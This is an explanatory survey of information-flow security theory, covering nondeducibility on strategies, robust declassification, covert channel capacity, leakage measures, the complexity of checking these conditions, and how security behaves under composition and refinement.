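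Speed matters even for systems without memory, because designers often limit the number of questions. A device may replace its key after a fixed number of uses, or a website may lock an account after several wrong passwords. If low users work together, as O'Neill and colleagues assume they may, a limit of five questions per user lets a hundred of them ask five hundred questions about the same secret. Each user can also use the others' answers to choose what to ask.

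### Taking away the choice of question

A designer might instead stop attackers from choosing the inputs. Backes and Köpf (2008), in *Formally Bounding the Side-Channel Leakage in Unknown-Message Attacks*, compare attackers who can choose the messages a device processes, attackers who can only see them, and attackers who can do neither. They show that for some side channels, the first kind of attacker learns strictly more than the second from a given number of measurements, and the second learns strictly more than the third.

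In one example, the message is a position in a three-bit key, and the attacker observes the bit at that position. An attacker who chooses the messages can read the key in three steps. An attacker who sees randomly chosen messages and the resulting bits also learns the whole key eventually, but needs 5.5 observations on average because positions can repeat. An attacker who sees only the bits cannot tell which positions they came from. After many observations, this attacker knows how many of the key's bits are 1, but if there are two, the key could still be 011, 101 or 110.

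In this example, an attacker who can't choose the questions never learns part of the key, but that may not be true of a real device. Backes and Köpf studied a circuit for exponentiation, an operation used in some encryption schemes. They simulated small versions of it and looked for patterns that would extend to larger ones. Even an attacker who couldn't see the messages gained almost half of the information in the key from one timing measurement, and all of it from enough measurements.

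The result matters for message blinding, a standard defence that disguises each message before the device processes it, so that the running time no longer depends on the attacker's choice of message. For this circuit, Backes and Köpf found that blinding slowed the leak but did not stop it, so an attacker who cannot probe may still learn everything by observing for long enough.

### Attackers who can change the system

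Tampering can make a secure system leak. The secure version of the leaking program reads High's input before showing High the random bit. A tamperer who swapped those two steps would turn it into the leaking program. A proof that the original satisfies nondeducibility on strategies would still be correct, but it would not apply to the modified program.

*Robust Declassification* (Zdancewic and Myers, 2001) introduced a condition for systems that attackers may be able to influence and that declassify information, which means deliberately releasing high information to low users. Such a system already fails nondeducibility, so the condition aims to stop an attacker from turning an intended release into a larger one. It requires that an active attacker, who watches and also changes the system, learn no more than a passive one, who only watches.

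Myers, Sabelfeld and Zdancewic, in *Enforcing Robust Declassification and Qualified Robustness*, adapted the condition to programs. Their first example has a public variable x, a secret z and a public variable y. If x is true, the program copies z into y, and otherwise it does nothing. Whether this is robust depends on what the attacker can change:

- An attacker who can set x decides *whether* the program releases a secret.
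- An attacker who can copy another secret into z decides *which* secret it releases.
- An attacker who can change neither variable has no control over the release, so the program is robust against this attacker.

Two labels on each part of a system describe an attacker's power. One records whether the attacker can read that part, and the other whether the attacker can alter it. The attacker may set alterable data to any value and replace alterable code with different code. This description covers a program that runs partly on an attacker's machines, and also an ordinary user who types something unexpected. A probing observer therefore counts as an active attacker whenever Low's inputs affect what the system releases.

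Robust declassification requires that if two possible secrets look the same to the attacker under one attack, which may consist of doing nothing, they look the same under every other attack. The constructed system with two secret bits fails this test if Low can choose q. Two cases that differ only in z₁ look the same to a low user who asks for z₂, but not to one who asks for z₁.

Robustness does not limit how much a system releases. A program that publishes every secret it holds is robust, because an active attacker has nothing more to learn. Myers and colleagues see robustness as a way to divide up the work of reviewing a system. If the system is robust, a reviewer can check whether its releases are acceptable when nobody attacks it, without having to consider every possible attack.

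The condition is also too strict for many useful systems. A password checker fails it because the user's guess determines what the answer reveals. If the password is 8, a guess of 7 does not distinguish 8 from 9, but a guess of 8 does. To allow for such cases, Myers and colleagues let a programmer *endorse* an untrusted value, that is, mark it as one the program may treat as trusted. A program with endorsements can satisfy a weaker condition, qualified robustness, which allows attackers limited influence over releases, but somebody has to judge whether each endorsement is safe.

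Askarov and Myers point out that early versions of robustness automatically accepted any program that does not terminate, even one that releases information improperly while running. These versions therefore could not detect improper releases in servers, which are meant to keep running and are constantly exposed to probing. Askarov and Myers replaced them with a framework for describing how far attackers can influence what they come to know.

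### Judging a leak by the harm it allows

Nondeducibility fails whenever an observer can rule out a high input, whether or not anyone could use that information. Jamroga and Tabatabaei, in *Information Security as Strategic (In)effectivity*, propose judging a leak by what it enables an attacker to do.

Some banks ask telephone callers for their mother's maiden name to confirm who they are. Suppose a customer writes a blog post that mentions an ancestor's maiden name. If the ancestor is her mother, a stranger could use the name to get into her account, but her grandmother's maiden name would probably be useless to the stranger. The names alone don't show which one is dangerous, because that depends on how the bank uses them.

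Jamroga and Tabatabaei model this as a game in which the customer is High and the stranger is Low. The mother's maiden name is either A or B, and the grandmother's is either C or D. Low can read the blog and then try a name at the bank. Both versions of the blog fail noninterference. They also fail nondeducibility on inputs, because once Low reads one name, Low can rule out the other.

But the two leaks have different consequences. If the blog gives the mother's name, Low has a strategy that always works, which is to read the name there and give it to the bank. If the blog gives the grandmother's name, Low still does not know whether to try A or B. Jamroga and Tabatabaei call a system effectively secure if Low has no strategy that *guarantees* a violation of the system's goal, which here is to keep strangers out of the account. Only the version with the grandmother's name is effectively secure.

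An attacker can sometimes do harm without any leak, for instance because a bank accepts any name at all. To separate bad information flow from bad design, one can compare the system with an idealised version that allows the same actions but hides enough from Low to satisfy noninterference. If Low can do no more harm in the real system than in the idealised one, the leaks are not what makes the system vulnerable.

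This approach suits probing because it considers what Low can do as well as what Low can see. In the constructed system, suppose z₁ is part of a bank code and z₂ is the answer to a trivia question. If Low can request only z₂, Low may be harmless, even though the system leaks z₂ completely. If Low can choose which value to request, Low can get z₁.

However, effective security is a weak standard, because it rules out only attacks that are certain to succeed. With only two possible names, Low can get into the account half the time by guessing, yet the system still counts as effectively secure. It would also count as effectively secure if a leak reduced a million possible names to two, although the leak would make a correct guess far more likely.

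The verdict also depends on listing the right goals in advance. The grandmother's name is harmless only until another service uses it as the answer to a security question, and the customer cannot then make it secret again. Nondeducibility is stricter partly because it does not depend on predicting how an attacker might use leaked information.

### Agents that probe other agents

O'Neill and colleagues define users as agents, including people and programs, so these results apply whenever one agent can question another. To choose the right condition for a system, a designer must find out what the target can see that the prober cannot, and whether the target's inputs depend on it. If they do not, nondeducibility on inputs is enough to stop the prober from ruling anything out. If they do, or if nobody can be sure, the system needs nondeducibility on strategies.

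The leak occurs even though Alice and the records program both behave as intended, and neither can detect it. The code on Alice's screen and the bits that the records program enters both look random. Someone who watched only the high side would see ordinary requests and properly encrypted answers.

The designer can fix the constructed system the same way as the leaking program, by making High type its answer before seeing x. High can still respond to Low's question, but Low learns nothing from the reply.

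Low needs to know how High encodes a message in order to read it, but Low can find this out by experiment. Suppose x is a fair coin toss, and Low asks for z₁ twenty times. If High follows the rule, the answers always agree. If High ignores its screen and types a fixed sequence, Low receives twenty random bits, and the chance that they all agree is 1 in 524,288. Twenty identical answers are therefore strong evidence that High is responding to x.

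Low must still work out whether High is sending z₁ or its opposite. If Low already knows z₂, it can ask for z₂ and check whether the answer is correct. As long as High treats both questions the same way, one test is enough, and Low can then read any other secret High holds.

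## How much information can leak?

Nondeducibility and the strategy condition are both pass-or-fail tests, so they don't measure how fast a system leaks. A system that lets High send one bit a year fails the strategy condition, just as the leaking program does, while another system can pass it and still reveal nearly everything High types. To measure the speed of a leak, researchers used information theory, which Claude Shannon founded in the 1940s to study communication over noisy lines.

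### Bits per round

In 1987 Millen, in *Covert Channel Capacity*, treated a computer as a channel, with High's actions going in and Low's observations coming out. The calculation starts from entropy, which measures uncertainty in bits. If a bit equals 1 with probability q, its entropy is

H(q) = −q log₂ q − (1 − q) log₂(1 − q).

A fair coin toss has an entropy of 1, and a bit that is always the same has an entropy of 0. The mutual information between High's input X and Low's output Y is the amount by which knowing X reduces the uncertainty about Y:

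I(X;Y) = H(Y) − H(Y | X).

The mutual information between X and Y is zero exactly when they are independent. It depends on how often High uses each input, and the channel capacity is the largest value High can achieve. With a suitable code, High can send at any average rate below the capacity with errors as rare as it likes, but it cannot do this at any rate above the capacity.

In the leaking program, Low receives x XOR y, where x is the bit the program picks and y is the bit High types. Let q be the probability that x is 1, and suppose High types without knowing x. Treat High's bit as the channel's input X and Low's bit as its output Y. Once y is known, Low's bit is uncertain only because of x, so H(Y | X) = H(q). High can raise H(Y) to its maximum of 1 by typing 0 and 1 equally often. The capacity is therefore 1 − H(q), a formula that Millen derived for a similar machine. If x is equally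 likely to be 0 or 1, the capacity is 0. If x is 1 one time in ten, H(q) is about 0.47 and the capacity is about 0.53 bits per round.

If High looks at the screen, it can send any bit without error, so each round carries one bit. Low receives only one bit per round, so no strategy can do better.

| Probability that x is 1 | Capacity with blind inputs | Capacity with strategies | Nondeducibility on inputs |
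|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 0 | 1 | holds |
| 1/4 | 0.19 | 1 | holds |
| 1/10 | 0.53 | 1 | holds |
| 1/100 | 0.92 | 1 | holds |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | fails |

Nondeducibility on inputs holds as long as x can take both values, even when High can send almost a full bit per round without seeing x. A Trojan horse that reads x from the screen can leak a 512-bit key in 512 rounds. One that ignores the screen needs about 964 rounds if x is 1 with probability 0.1, and can never leak the key if x is equally likely to be 0 or 1.

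### The screen that seemed irrelevant

Millen's machine stores one bit. Any command from any user flips it, and every user can read it. The machine fails noninterference because a high command changes what Low sees. But if the other users are equally likely to issue an odd or even number of commands, and Low does not know which, Low's observation is independent of High's commands. The capacity is then zero, and Millen concluded that noninterference can be too pessimistic.

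The calculation assumes that High's commands are independent of everyone else's. Millen also left High's own screen out of the model, describing outputs to users other than the receiver as "irrelevant to the flow". But on this machine, High can also look at the stored bit. If High has the last turn before Low looks, it can check the bit and flip it only if it differs from the one High wants to send, which sends Low one bit without error every time. High's commands then depend on the other users' commands, which violates the independence assumption. Wittbold and Johnson's 1990 counterexample works the same way.

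### Shannon's side information

Shannon had solved the general problem in 1958. Suppose a channel has a state that changes at random, and the sender sees the current state before choosing an input, but the receiver does not. Engineers call the sender's extra knowledge side information. Keshet, Steinberg and Merhav, in *Channel Coding in the Presence of Side Information*, explain that Shannon replaced this channel with an ordinary one whose inputs are functions from states to the original inputs. They call these functions strategies. If T is the strategy, chosen independently of the state, the capacity is

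C = max I(T;Y),

where the maximum is over all ways of choosing T at random.

The leaking program has two states, x = 0 and x = 1, and two inputs, so there are four functions from states to inputs. These are the same four strategies that High had in the state-machine version. A blind High can use only the two that ignore the screen. Allowing all four raises the capacity from 1 − H(q) to 1.

Keshet and colleagues add that the sender never needs more functions than the channel has outputs, so two functions are enough here. High uses the two that respond to the screen. Keshet and colleagues also note that High gains nothing by remembering earlier states if each state is independent of the earlier ones.

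According to Clark and Hunt, Shannon's paper already contains Wittbold and Johnson's example as a state machine. Shannon was studying how side information could help a sender communicate, so the increase in capacity was an advantage, but in a secure system it is a leak.

Treating strategies as the inputs also avoids a difficulty that *Formal approaches to information hiding* (2011) identifies in interactive systems. The usual way to calculate capacity requires that the probability of each output, given each input, stay the same however the sender chooses inputs. In the leaking program with a fair x, this probability changes with High's strategy. When High types 0, Low receives 0 half the time if High types blindly, always if High copies the screen, and never if High types the opposite of what it shows.

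The same work proposes replacing mutual information with directed information, which measures how much the inputs up to each moment reveal about the next output, given the earlier outputs. But directed information also misses this leak if we take High's typed bits as the inputs. With a fair x, the bits High types to send a message are independent of everything Low receives, so the directed information is zero. If we instead take High's strategies as the inputs, as Shannon did, the probabilities stay fixed and the ordinary formula gives the correct answer of one bit.

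### Leaks through likelihood

A program can satisfy the strategy condition and still have a nonzero capacity. Consider the version of the leaking program that shows x only after High has typed, and suppose x is 1 with probability 0.1. This program satisfies the condition because Low may receive either bit whatever strategy High follows. But Low receives High's bit correctly nine times in ten, so High can send about 0.53 bits per round by typing without knowing x, and no other strategy sends more.

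Stronger possibilistic conditions have the same limitation. One of these is McCullough's restrictiveness, which was designed to still hold when secure systems are connected. In a talk described by Sandhu (1991) in *Report on the Computer Security Foundations Workshop III*, Ira Moskowitz gave an example of a channel that restrictiveness does not eliminate and calculated its capacity as 919 bits per second. Moskowitz and Costich (1992), in *A Classical Automata Approach to Noninterference Type Problems*, explain that such channels arise when High and Low know the probabilities of the system's nondeterministic transitions.

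At 919 bits per second, a 512-bit key would leak in just over half a second. The Orange Book, the US government's guide to rating secure computers, suggested treating 100 bits per second as a high rate. Millen later explained that this figure came from the speed of many computer terminals of the time, and that some hardware channels carrying thousands of bits per second are nearly unavoidable. Sandhu reports that a panel at the 1990 workshop discussed covert channels of 200,000 bits per second.

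The rate per second also depends on how often Low looks. In the 1987 paper, Millen points out that if Low looks too often, High has usually not had time to act, so each look reveals little. If Low looks very rarely, each look may reveal more, but the rate per second falls towards zero.

### Two systems can leak faster than one

Todd Wittbold's work at Mitre on controlled signalling systems showed that a designer who measures each channel separately can underestimate the total leak. In these systems, a high program and a low program cooperate and take turns. High's inputs change the state of a deterministic machine, and Low chooses inputs to find out what High did. Low therefore needs a strategy too, unlike in the 1990 counterexample.

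*The Serial Product of Controlled Signalling Systems* (Trostle, 1991) defines capacity in terms of exchanges, each of which is one turn by High followed by one turn by Low. For a fixed low strategy, let N(n) be the number of different views Low could have after n exchanges. High can use each view to stand for a different message, so the rate is the long-run value of log₂ N(n) / n, in bits per exchange. The capacity is the highest such rate over all low strategies.

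The "serial product" of two systems gives High and Low access to both. At each turn, a program uses one system while the other stays unchanged, and nothing passes between them. Sandhu reports that Wittbold found a pair whose serial product has more than one and a half times the capacity of either system alone, even though each program still gets only one turn per exchange.

Trostle's example uses two copies of the same nine-state machine. High can load two bits into a copy in one turn, but Low needs two turns to read them. High must then spend a turn clearing the copy before loading it again. With one copy, the obvious method sends two bits in three exchanges, because High has nothing useful to do in the second and Low has nothing to read in the third. With copies A and B, the programs can fill the gaps:

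| Exchange | High's turn | Low's turn |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Loads two bits into A | Reads the first bit from A |
| 2 | Clears B | Reads the second bit from A |
| 3 | Loads two bits into B | Reads the first bit from B |
| 4 | Clears A | Reads the second bit from B |

This sends four bits in four exchanges. Trostle proves that the capacity of one copy is below one bit per exchange, whatever the programs do, while the capacity of the pair is at least one bit.

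The gain disappears if High can always do in one turn what it could do in two successive turns, and can choose to leave the machine unchanged. High could then clear and reload a copy in a single turn. Trostle proves that, for all such systems, the capacity of a pair equals that of the faster system.

Leaks can also combine across a network. Sandhu reports that Wittbold, at the same workshop, described pairs of Trojan horses spread across many computers. The pairs use each computer both as a covert channel and as a relay for data from the others, so the channels' capacities add up.

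### How leaks grow over time

A system can leak little on average and still pose a serious risk. Suppose it reveals a whole cryptographic key one time in eight and nothing otherwise. On average it leaks only an eighth of the key's bits, but an attacker has at least a one-in-eight chance of getting the key. *Quantifying information flow in interactive systems* therefore uses min-entropy leakage, the base-2 logarithm of the factor by which observing the system increases the chance of guessing the secret in one try. If High types a fair bit into the harmless twin with the biased x, one round raises Low's chance of guessing the bit from 1/2 to 9/10. The factor is 1.8, so the leakage is about 0.85 bits, compared with 0.53 bits of mutual information.

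For a deterministic system, the largest possible min-entropy leakage is the logarithm of the number of different views Low could have under its best strategy. The paper's main theorem is that, in finite-state systems, this leakage grows either at most logarithmically or linearly with the number of steps. It cannot grow like the square root of the number of steps, for example. An algorithm can tell the two cases apart in polynomial time.

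A relay that passes one high bit to Low at every step leaks 1,000 bits in 1,000 steps. One of the paper's schedulers lets High take a shared resource from Low once, keep it for as long as High wants, and then give it back permanently. High can send information only by choosing when to start and stop. In 1,000 steps there are about half a million ways to do this, or about 19 bits.

The paper treats logarithmic leaks as safe and proportional ones as dangerous, but acknowledges that this will not suit every situation. For example, 19 bits are a small part of a 512-bit key but more than enough to reveal a four-digit code.

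The theorem extends to nondeterministic systems if we assume that High controls all the system's choices. This assumption is too pessimistic for the harmless twin with a fair x. The twin can send Low any sequence of bits, so the theorem would give a leak of one bit per round, even though High cannot send anything. The paper left open how leaks grow when the system's choices do not depend on the secret, as in both the leaking program and its twin.

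*Beware of Greeks bearing entanglement?* (Mestel 2022) shows that the capacity of such systems is computable for any fixed number of rounds, because High and Low need only deterministic strategies, and there are finitely many of these. One example is a scheduler that gives a resource to whichever user has received it less often and breaks ties at random. Low always asks for the resource, while High sends a 1 by always asking and a 0 by never asking. After one round, Low can guess High's bit correctly three times in four. After two rounds, Low knows the bit, because if High asked both times, it must have received the resource once.

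Mestel also asks whether High and Low could leak more information by sharing quantum entanglement, which lets separated particles give correlated measurement results that no classical system can reproduce. The system itself does not have to use any quantum technology. Entanglement can increase the capacity if Low also sends inputs to the system, but it cannot create a leak where the capacity was zero. No algorithm can calculate the capacity with entanglement for every system, even approximately, though Mestel gives a method for finding upper bounds.

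## Can the stronger condition be checked and preserved?

A designer who wants a system to satisfy nondeducibility on strategies needs a way to check that it does. The system should also stay secure when someone connects it to another system or makes choices the design left open.

The definition does not provide a method, because even a small machine can have infinitely many runs and strategies. Cassez and colleagues found algorithms for machines with a shared clock and finitely many states, and worked out how hard each condition is to check:

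| Condition | Difficulty of checking |
|---|---|
| Nondeducibility on inputs | PSPACE-complete |
| Nondeducibility on strategies | EXPSPACE-complete |
| Restrictiveness | Polynomial time |

PSPACE contains the problems that a program can solve with memory that grows polynomially with the size of the input. EXPSPACE allows the memory to grow exponentially. A problem is complete for a class if it belongs to the class and is at least as hard as every other problem in it. Some problems in EXPSPACE provably have no polynomial-time algorithm, so no method of checking the strategy condition can be fast on every machine.

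### Searching for a leak

To check nondeducibility on inputs, the algorithm looks for a low view v and a high sequence α of the same length that never occur in the same run. It builds both one step at a time and keeps a record of two things:

- a state s that ends some run with the low view v, which shows that v is possible
- the set T of all states the machine could have reached if High had played α and Low had seen v

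If T becomes empty, v rules out α. Suppose both users of the printer without false alarms send a page and Low sees "busy". The algorithm compares this view with the high sequence 0. No run with that sequence shows Low "busy", so T is empty and the printer fails the check.

The algorithm doesn't need to store how it reached the current s and T. A machine with n states has at most n × 2ⁿ such pairs, so if there is a leak, the algorithm can find one within that many steps. The search may take a very long time, but each pair takes little memory because T needs only one bit per state.

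For the strategy condition, the algorithm searches for a low view and a high strategy that excludes it. High chooses actions using what High has seen, so the algorithm has to track what Cassez and colleagues call High's knowledge set. This set contains the states that fit High's view so far, assuming that Low's view has so far matched the one High wants to exclude. Cassez and colleagues prove that if any strategy excludes the view, so does one that uses only the time and the current knowledge set.

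The five-state version of the 1990 counterexample shows how this works. At the first step, the machine moves to s₁ or s₂, which differ in a bit x. At the second step, it shows Low the exclusive-or of x and High's action. Suppose High wants to prevent Low from seeing a 1. We can compare the original machine with one that has the same transitions but hides x from High:

| High's screen | Knowledge set after the first step | High's action | States left in which Low sees 1 |
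|---|---|---|---|
| Shows x | {s₁} | 0 | none |
| Shows x | {s₂} | 1 | none |
| Blank | {s₁, s₂} | 0 | s₄, reached from s₂ |
| Blank | {s₁, s₂} | 1 | s₄, reached from s₁ |

When High can see x, High can choose a different action for each knowledge set and exclude the view in both cases. With the blank screen, High has only one knowledge set and neither action excludes the view, so the blank-screen machine satisfies the strategy condition.

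This search needs more memory because a strategy has to work whatever High sees. The algorithm must therefore keep every knowledge set that High might have at a given time, instead of a single set T. For a machine with 40 states, one set takes 40 bits. There are 2⁴⁰ possible sets, so recording which of them the algorithm is keeping can take 2⁴⁰ bits, or about 137 gigabytes.

Cassez and colleagues show that no algorithm can avoid this kind of growth in general. Their proof uses Blind–Peek, a game played with a box of stacked plates with holes in them. Two players take turns pushing one of their own plates in or out, and a player wins by lining up holes all the way through the box. The first player cannot see the positions of the second player's plates. Deciding whether the first player can force a win was already known to be EXPSPACE-complete.

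The reduction translates each game into a machine in which Low's actions stand for the first player's moves. High sees all the moves and makes claims about which holes are open. The machine secretly tracks only one plate, so it needs few states, but High's knowledge set covers every plate and so represents the whole position. High can exclude some low view exactly when the first player can force a win. Any fast way to check the strategy condition would therefore also solve the game quickly.

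For asynchronous machines, where the two conditions coincide, both are PSPACE-complete. The extra cost appears only when strategies make a difference.

### A cheaper test

McCullough (1990), in *A hookup theorem for multilevel security*, recommended restrictiveness as a policy for trusted systems. Cassez and colleagues adapt it to clocked machines using an unwinding relation, which pairs states that Low should never be able to tell apart. It is a symmetric relation ~ with three properties:

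1. The starting state is related to itself.
2. If s ~ t, Low sees the same thing in s and t.
3. Suppose s ~ t, and the machine can move from s to s′ when High plays a and Low plays b. Then for every high action a′, the machine can move from t to some t′ when High plays a′ and Low plays b, with s′ ~ t′.

A machine is restrictive if it has such a relation. The third property means that whatever High does, the machine can still do something that looks the same to Low, now and later.

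Restrictiveness implies the strategy condition. Given any run with low view v and any high strategy π, we can build a second run that follows π and stays related to the first. At each step, π picks High's action, and Low acts as in the first run. The third property provides a related next state, and by the second property Low sees the same thing there. The second run therefore has low view v, so π does not exclude v.

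To look for an unwinding relation, the algorithm discards unreachable states and groups the rest by what Low sees. If High's action affects which groups the machine can move to from some remaining state, no unwinding relation exists and the algorithm stops. If two states in the same group can lead to different groups, the algorithm splits the group and checks again. When no group needs splitting, states in the same group are related.

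On the leaking machine, the algorithm stops almost immediately because High's action in s₁ determines whether Low sees 0 or 1 next. There are never more groups than states, which keeps the work manageable. Cassez and colleagues' bound on the number of steps is proportional to |A_H|² × |A_L| × |S|³, where A_H and A_L are the sets of high and low actions and S is the set of states. With 40 states, two high actions and one low action, this product is 256,000.

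### Secure systems that the test rejects

The blank-screen machine satisfies the strategy condition but is not restrictive. The definition of an unwinding relation does not depend on what High sees, so hiding x from High cannot change the result.

There is some reason to reject this machine, because if Low learned that it was in s₁, Low could work out High's next action from the next low observation. Restrictiveness protects against this by requiring the machine to be secure from every state it can reach. Cassez and colleagues point out that neither form of nondeducibility guarantees security from every reachable state. A designer who trusts x to stay secret could instead model the machine as picking x during the second step, after High has chosen an action. The new model looks the same to users but is restrictive.

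Cassez and colleagues' own example is harder to justify rejecting. At the first step, High's action has the following effect:

- If High plays 0, the machine moves to s₁, where it has not yet decided what to show Low.
- If High plays 1, it moves to s₂, where it will show Low only 0s, or to s₃, where it will show Low only 1s after the current step.

Low sees 0 in all three states. From s₁, the machine chooses at the next step whether to show Low only 0s or only 1s from then on. High has no further influence. Low can therefore see either sequence whatever strategy High follows, so the machine satisfies the strategy condition.

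An unwinding relation would have to relate s₁ to s₂ or s₃. But s₁ can lead to both sequences, while s₂ and s₃ can each lead to only one. The machine fails restrictiveness because High's action affects *when* the machine selects a sequence, even though Low can never observe that timing.

Any system that passes the restrictiveness test, which takes little computation, satisfies the strategy condition, but a system can fail the test without leaking. Cassez and colleagues recommend restrictiveness for automated checking but do not determine how many practical systems it would wrongly reject.

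They also describe a more realistic system that passes. Two programs, one high and one low, run on a processor with a shared unit for hard instructions such as multiplication. If the unit gives priority to whichever program it did not serve last, Low can submit a hard instruction and see whether it is delayed. A delay on the first instruction means that High submitted a hard one too, so the processor fails even nondeducibility on inputs. If the unit instead serves High only at even times and Low only at odd times, High cannot delay Low, and the design is restrictive. The unit must stay idle during a program's turn if that program has no work for it, even if the other program is waiting.

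Beutner and Finkbeiner's HyperATL* is a logic for hyperproperties, which are conditions on a whole set of runs instead of on each run separately. It leads to a different strict test, which rejects the blank-screen machine because HyperATL* strategies can use the whole system state, including the hidden x. Beutner and Finkbeiner's later Hyper Strategy Logic avoids this rejection, but checking its formula must be at least as hard, in the worst case, as checking the strategy condition directly.

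### Connecting secure systems

Engineers build large systems from parts and would like to check each part only once. But connecting two systems that satisfy nondeducibility on inputs can produce one that does not.

For example, the leaking program's high channel can be connected to an encoder that receives each bit x from the program and a bit z from the high user, then sends x XOR z back to the program. The encoder has no low channel, so it reveals nothing to Low by itself, and the leaking program satisfies nondeducibility on inputs. But in the combined system Low receives the high user's bit z, because the encoder carries out the strategy that a Trojan horse would have followed.

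Nondeducibility on strategies prevents this. The encoder and the high user together act on the program as a single high strategy, and the condition already covers every high strategy. The leaking program therefore fails the condition even before anyone connects the encoder.

The general result also has to cover parts that both have low channels. It states that connecting two machines that satisfy the strategy condition gives a machine that also satisfies it. Sandhu reports that Millen proved this at a workshop in June 1990, using a generalised version of Wittbold and Johnson's machines. Millen speculated that being preserved under such connections might be both necessary and sufficient for a condition to eliminate Trojan horses.

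This result concerns synchronous machines, although McLean describes it as one about asynchronous composition. McLean cites Millen's *Hookup Security for Synchronous Machines*, and according to Sandhu, Millen said that asynchronous models were more realistic and still needed attention. The difference matters because Cassez and colleagues note that BNDC, a similar condition for asynchronous systems, is not preserved under composition.

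### Why feedback causes trouble

McLean's 1994 theory explains why some conditions survive composition and others do not. Many possibilistic conditions require that, for any two runs of a system, a third run exists that combines parts of both. The conditions differ in which parts they combine:

| Condition | Taken from the first run | Taken from the second run | Left open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separability | High inputs and outputs | Low inputs and outputs | Nothing |
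| Generalized noninterference | High inputs | Low inputs and outputs | High outputs |

On clocked machines, separability implies the strategy condition. Given a strategy π and a low view v, let h be the high view from any run of the same length in which High follows π. By separability, some run combines h with v. High follows π in that run too, because π depends only on High's view. The converse is false, since the harmless twin of the leaking program satisfies the strategy condition but not separability.

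McLean considers three ways of connecting systems. In a product, two systems run side by side without communicating. In a cascade, the first sends its outputs to the second. With feedback, the second also sends outputs back to the first. All three preserve separability. Products and cascades also preserve generalized noninterference, but feedback does not always do so.

Separability is preserved when separable parts are connected. Given any two runs of the combined system, each part can combine its high events from the first run with its low events from the second. Every message between the parts is either high or low, so it comes from the same run in both parts, and what one part sends still matches what the other receives.

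Generalized noninterference does not fix the high outputs, so the first part's new run may contain different high messages. In a cascade, we can adjust the second part's run to accept them. With feedback, this adjustment may change what the second part sends back, which requires another adjustment to the first part, and so on. McLean shows that even if, for every moment, we can find a pair of runs that match until then, there may be no pair that matches forever.

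McCullough's example of an insecure combination, as McLean retells it, uses two systems that respond to each high input with a high output. When the first receives the low command "cancel", it eventually passes the command to the second. Each system may send Low the message "nothing to cancel", but only if it has responded to all its high inputs. Each satisfies generalized noninterference, because it could have responded to any high inputs before sending the message, and it may omit the message even when it has responded to them all.

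When the two are connected so that each system's high outputs become the other's high inputs, a single input from the high user circulates forever, and one of the systems is always processing it. If both systems send Low a message that there was nothing to cancel, Low knows that the high user entered nothing.

McLean also estimates how much a Trojan horse could send this way. Suppose an idle system reports "nothing to cancel" half the time, and a circulating input is equally likely to be in either system when the command arrives. Low then sees the following:

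| What Low sees | High entered nothing | High entered something |
|---|---|---|
| No report | 25% | 50% |
| A report from the first system only | 25% | 25% |
| A report from the second system only | 25% | 25% |
| Reports from both | 25% | 0% |

This channel has a capacity of half of log₂(5/4), or about 0.16 bits per use, close to McLean's figure of 0.17. Yet neither system leaks anything when used alone if each is fast enough to answer every input before the next one arrives. McLean advises designers to avoid feedback where they can.

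Separability is safe under feedback, but it rules out sending High an audit log of low events. High may still read the low channels directly. Restrictiveness allows such a log, and McCullough proved that connecting restrictive systems always produces a restrictive system.

### Composing interactive programs

Rafnsson and colleagues use strategies to describe a program's environment. They found that this leads to strong composition results. For example, running secure programs in parallel gives a secure pool. Their conditions also distinguish between hiding what a message contains and hiding whether anyone sent it.

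Rafnsson and Sabelfeld's *Compositional Information-flow Security for Interactive Systems* replaces strategies with environments that are themselves interactive systems, so one system can serve as another's environment. It compares a strict condition, under which a secret must not affect whether a program continues to produce low output, with a weaker one that allows this as long as the outputs that do appear are consistent. Several practical tools enforce the weaker condition, including Jif, JSFlow and SPARK Examiner.

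Combining two programs can violate the weaker condition even when they do not communicate. Suppose one program reads a secret number and sends Low a 0 if it is even, but sends nothing if it is odd. The other always sends Low a 1. Each satisfies the weaker condition by itself. When both run under a fair scheduler, which eventually gives each program a turn, Low may receive 0 and then 1 if the secret is even, but receives only a 1 if it is odd. These two runs differ in their first output, which even the weaker condition forbids.

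The stricter condition still holds after this kind of composition, whether or not the scheduler is fair. But Rafnsson and Sabelfeld found that it can fail if a system sends its output directly back to itself, because the returning messages can stop the system from making progress. A buffer fixes this by letting the system read those messages when it is ready.

The strategy condition for programs already rejects the program that sends a 0 only for even numbers, because High can prevent the 0 by typing an odd number. A team whose tool checks only the weaker condition would need another way to find such programs before running them together.

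### Leaks created by removing choices

Refinement replaces a system with one that allows only some of its behaviours. Developers do this whenever they turn an unfinished specification into working code. If every run of a specification has some property, such as never sending Low a number above 1, every run of a refinement has it too. But nondeducibility requires certain runs to *exist*, and a refinement may remove them.

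Suppose a specification reads a bit from High and allows the program to send Low either bit. Here are two programs that implement it:

| High types | Low receives | Specification | Program that always sends 0 | Program that copies High's bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | possible | possible | possible |
| 0 | 1 | possible | impossible | impossible |
| 1 | 0 | possible | possible | impossible |
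| 1 | 1 | possible | impossible | possible |

The specification does not describe high outputs, so it may not satisfy the conditions that also protect them, but it satisfies every other condition in this section. The program that always sends 0 is secure too, because it removes the same low output for both high inputs. The other program sends Low everything High types. A tester who compared its outputs with the specification would find no error, because the specification allows each of them. McLean gives a similar example: a system that allows every possible run is secure, but a refinement that echoes high input to Low is not.

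A refinement attack exploits a leak of this kind. The attacker might be the author of the code, or someone who can predict or control a scheduler. The strategy condition, restrictiveness and separability are all vulnerable to such attacks, so a proof that a specification is secure does not automatically apply to the finished code. McLean gives conditions under which a refinement stays secure. In essence, for any two runs it keeps, the refinement must also keep a suitable run that combines them.

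### Fixing the choices in advance

O'Neill and colleagues block some refinement attacks by requiring a program to be secure for every way of fixing its choices in advance. They represent these choices as an infinite list of 0s and 1s. Whenever the program reaches a choice between two commands, it takes the next item from the list and runs the first command for a 0 or the second for a 1.

Their condition rejects the harmless counterpart of the leaking program because that counterpart is safe only while x is unpredictable, which the specification does not guarantee. A programmer who can guarantee a fair coin toss can instead mark the choice as probabilistic, and then O'Neill and colleagues' condition on probabilities applies.

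Each choice also has a label, high or low. Suppose a program reads a bit from High and, if the bit is 1, makes a choice and ignores the result. Whatever the bit is, the program then makes a choice and sends the result to Low. If all choices take their results from a single list that starts 0, 1, Low receives 0 when High types 0 and 1 when High types 1. A low user who knows the list can therefore work out High's bit, even though neither choice depends on it directly.

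Separate lists for high and low choices solve this. The ignored choice uses an item from the high list, so the choice that Low sees always uses the first item from the low list. The finished program must also keep the two sources separate, because the leak returns if it draws both from one predictable sequence of random numbers.

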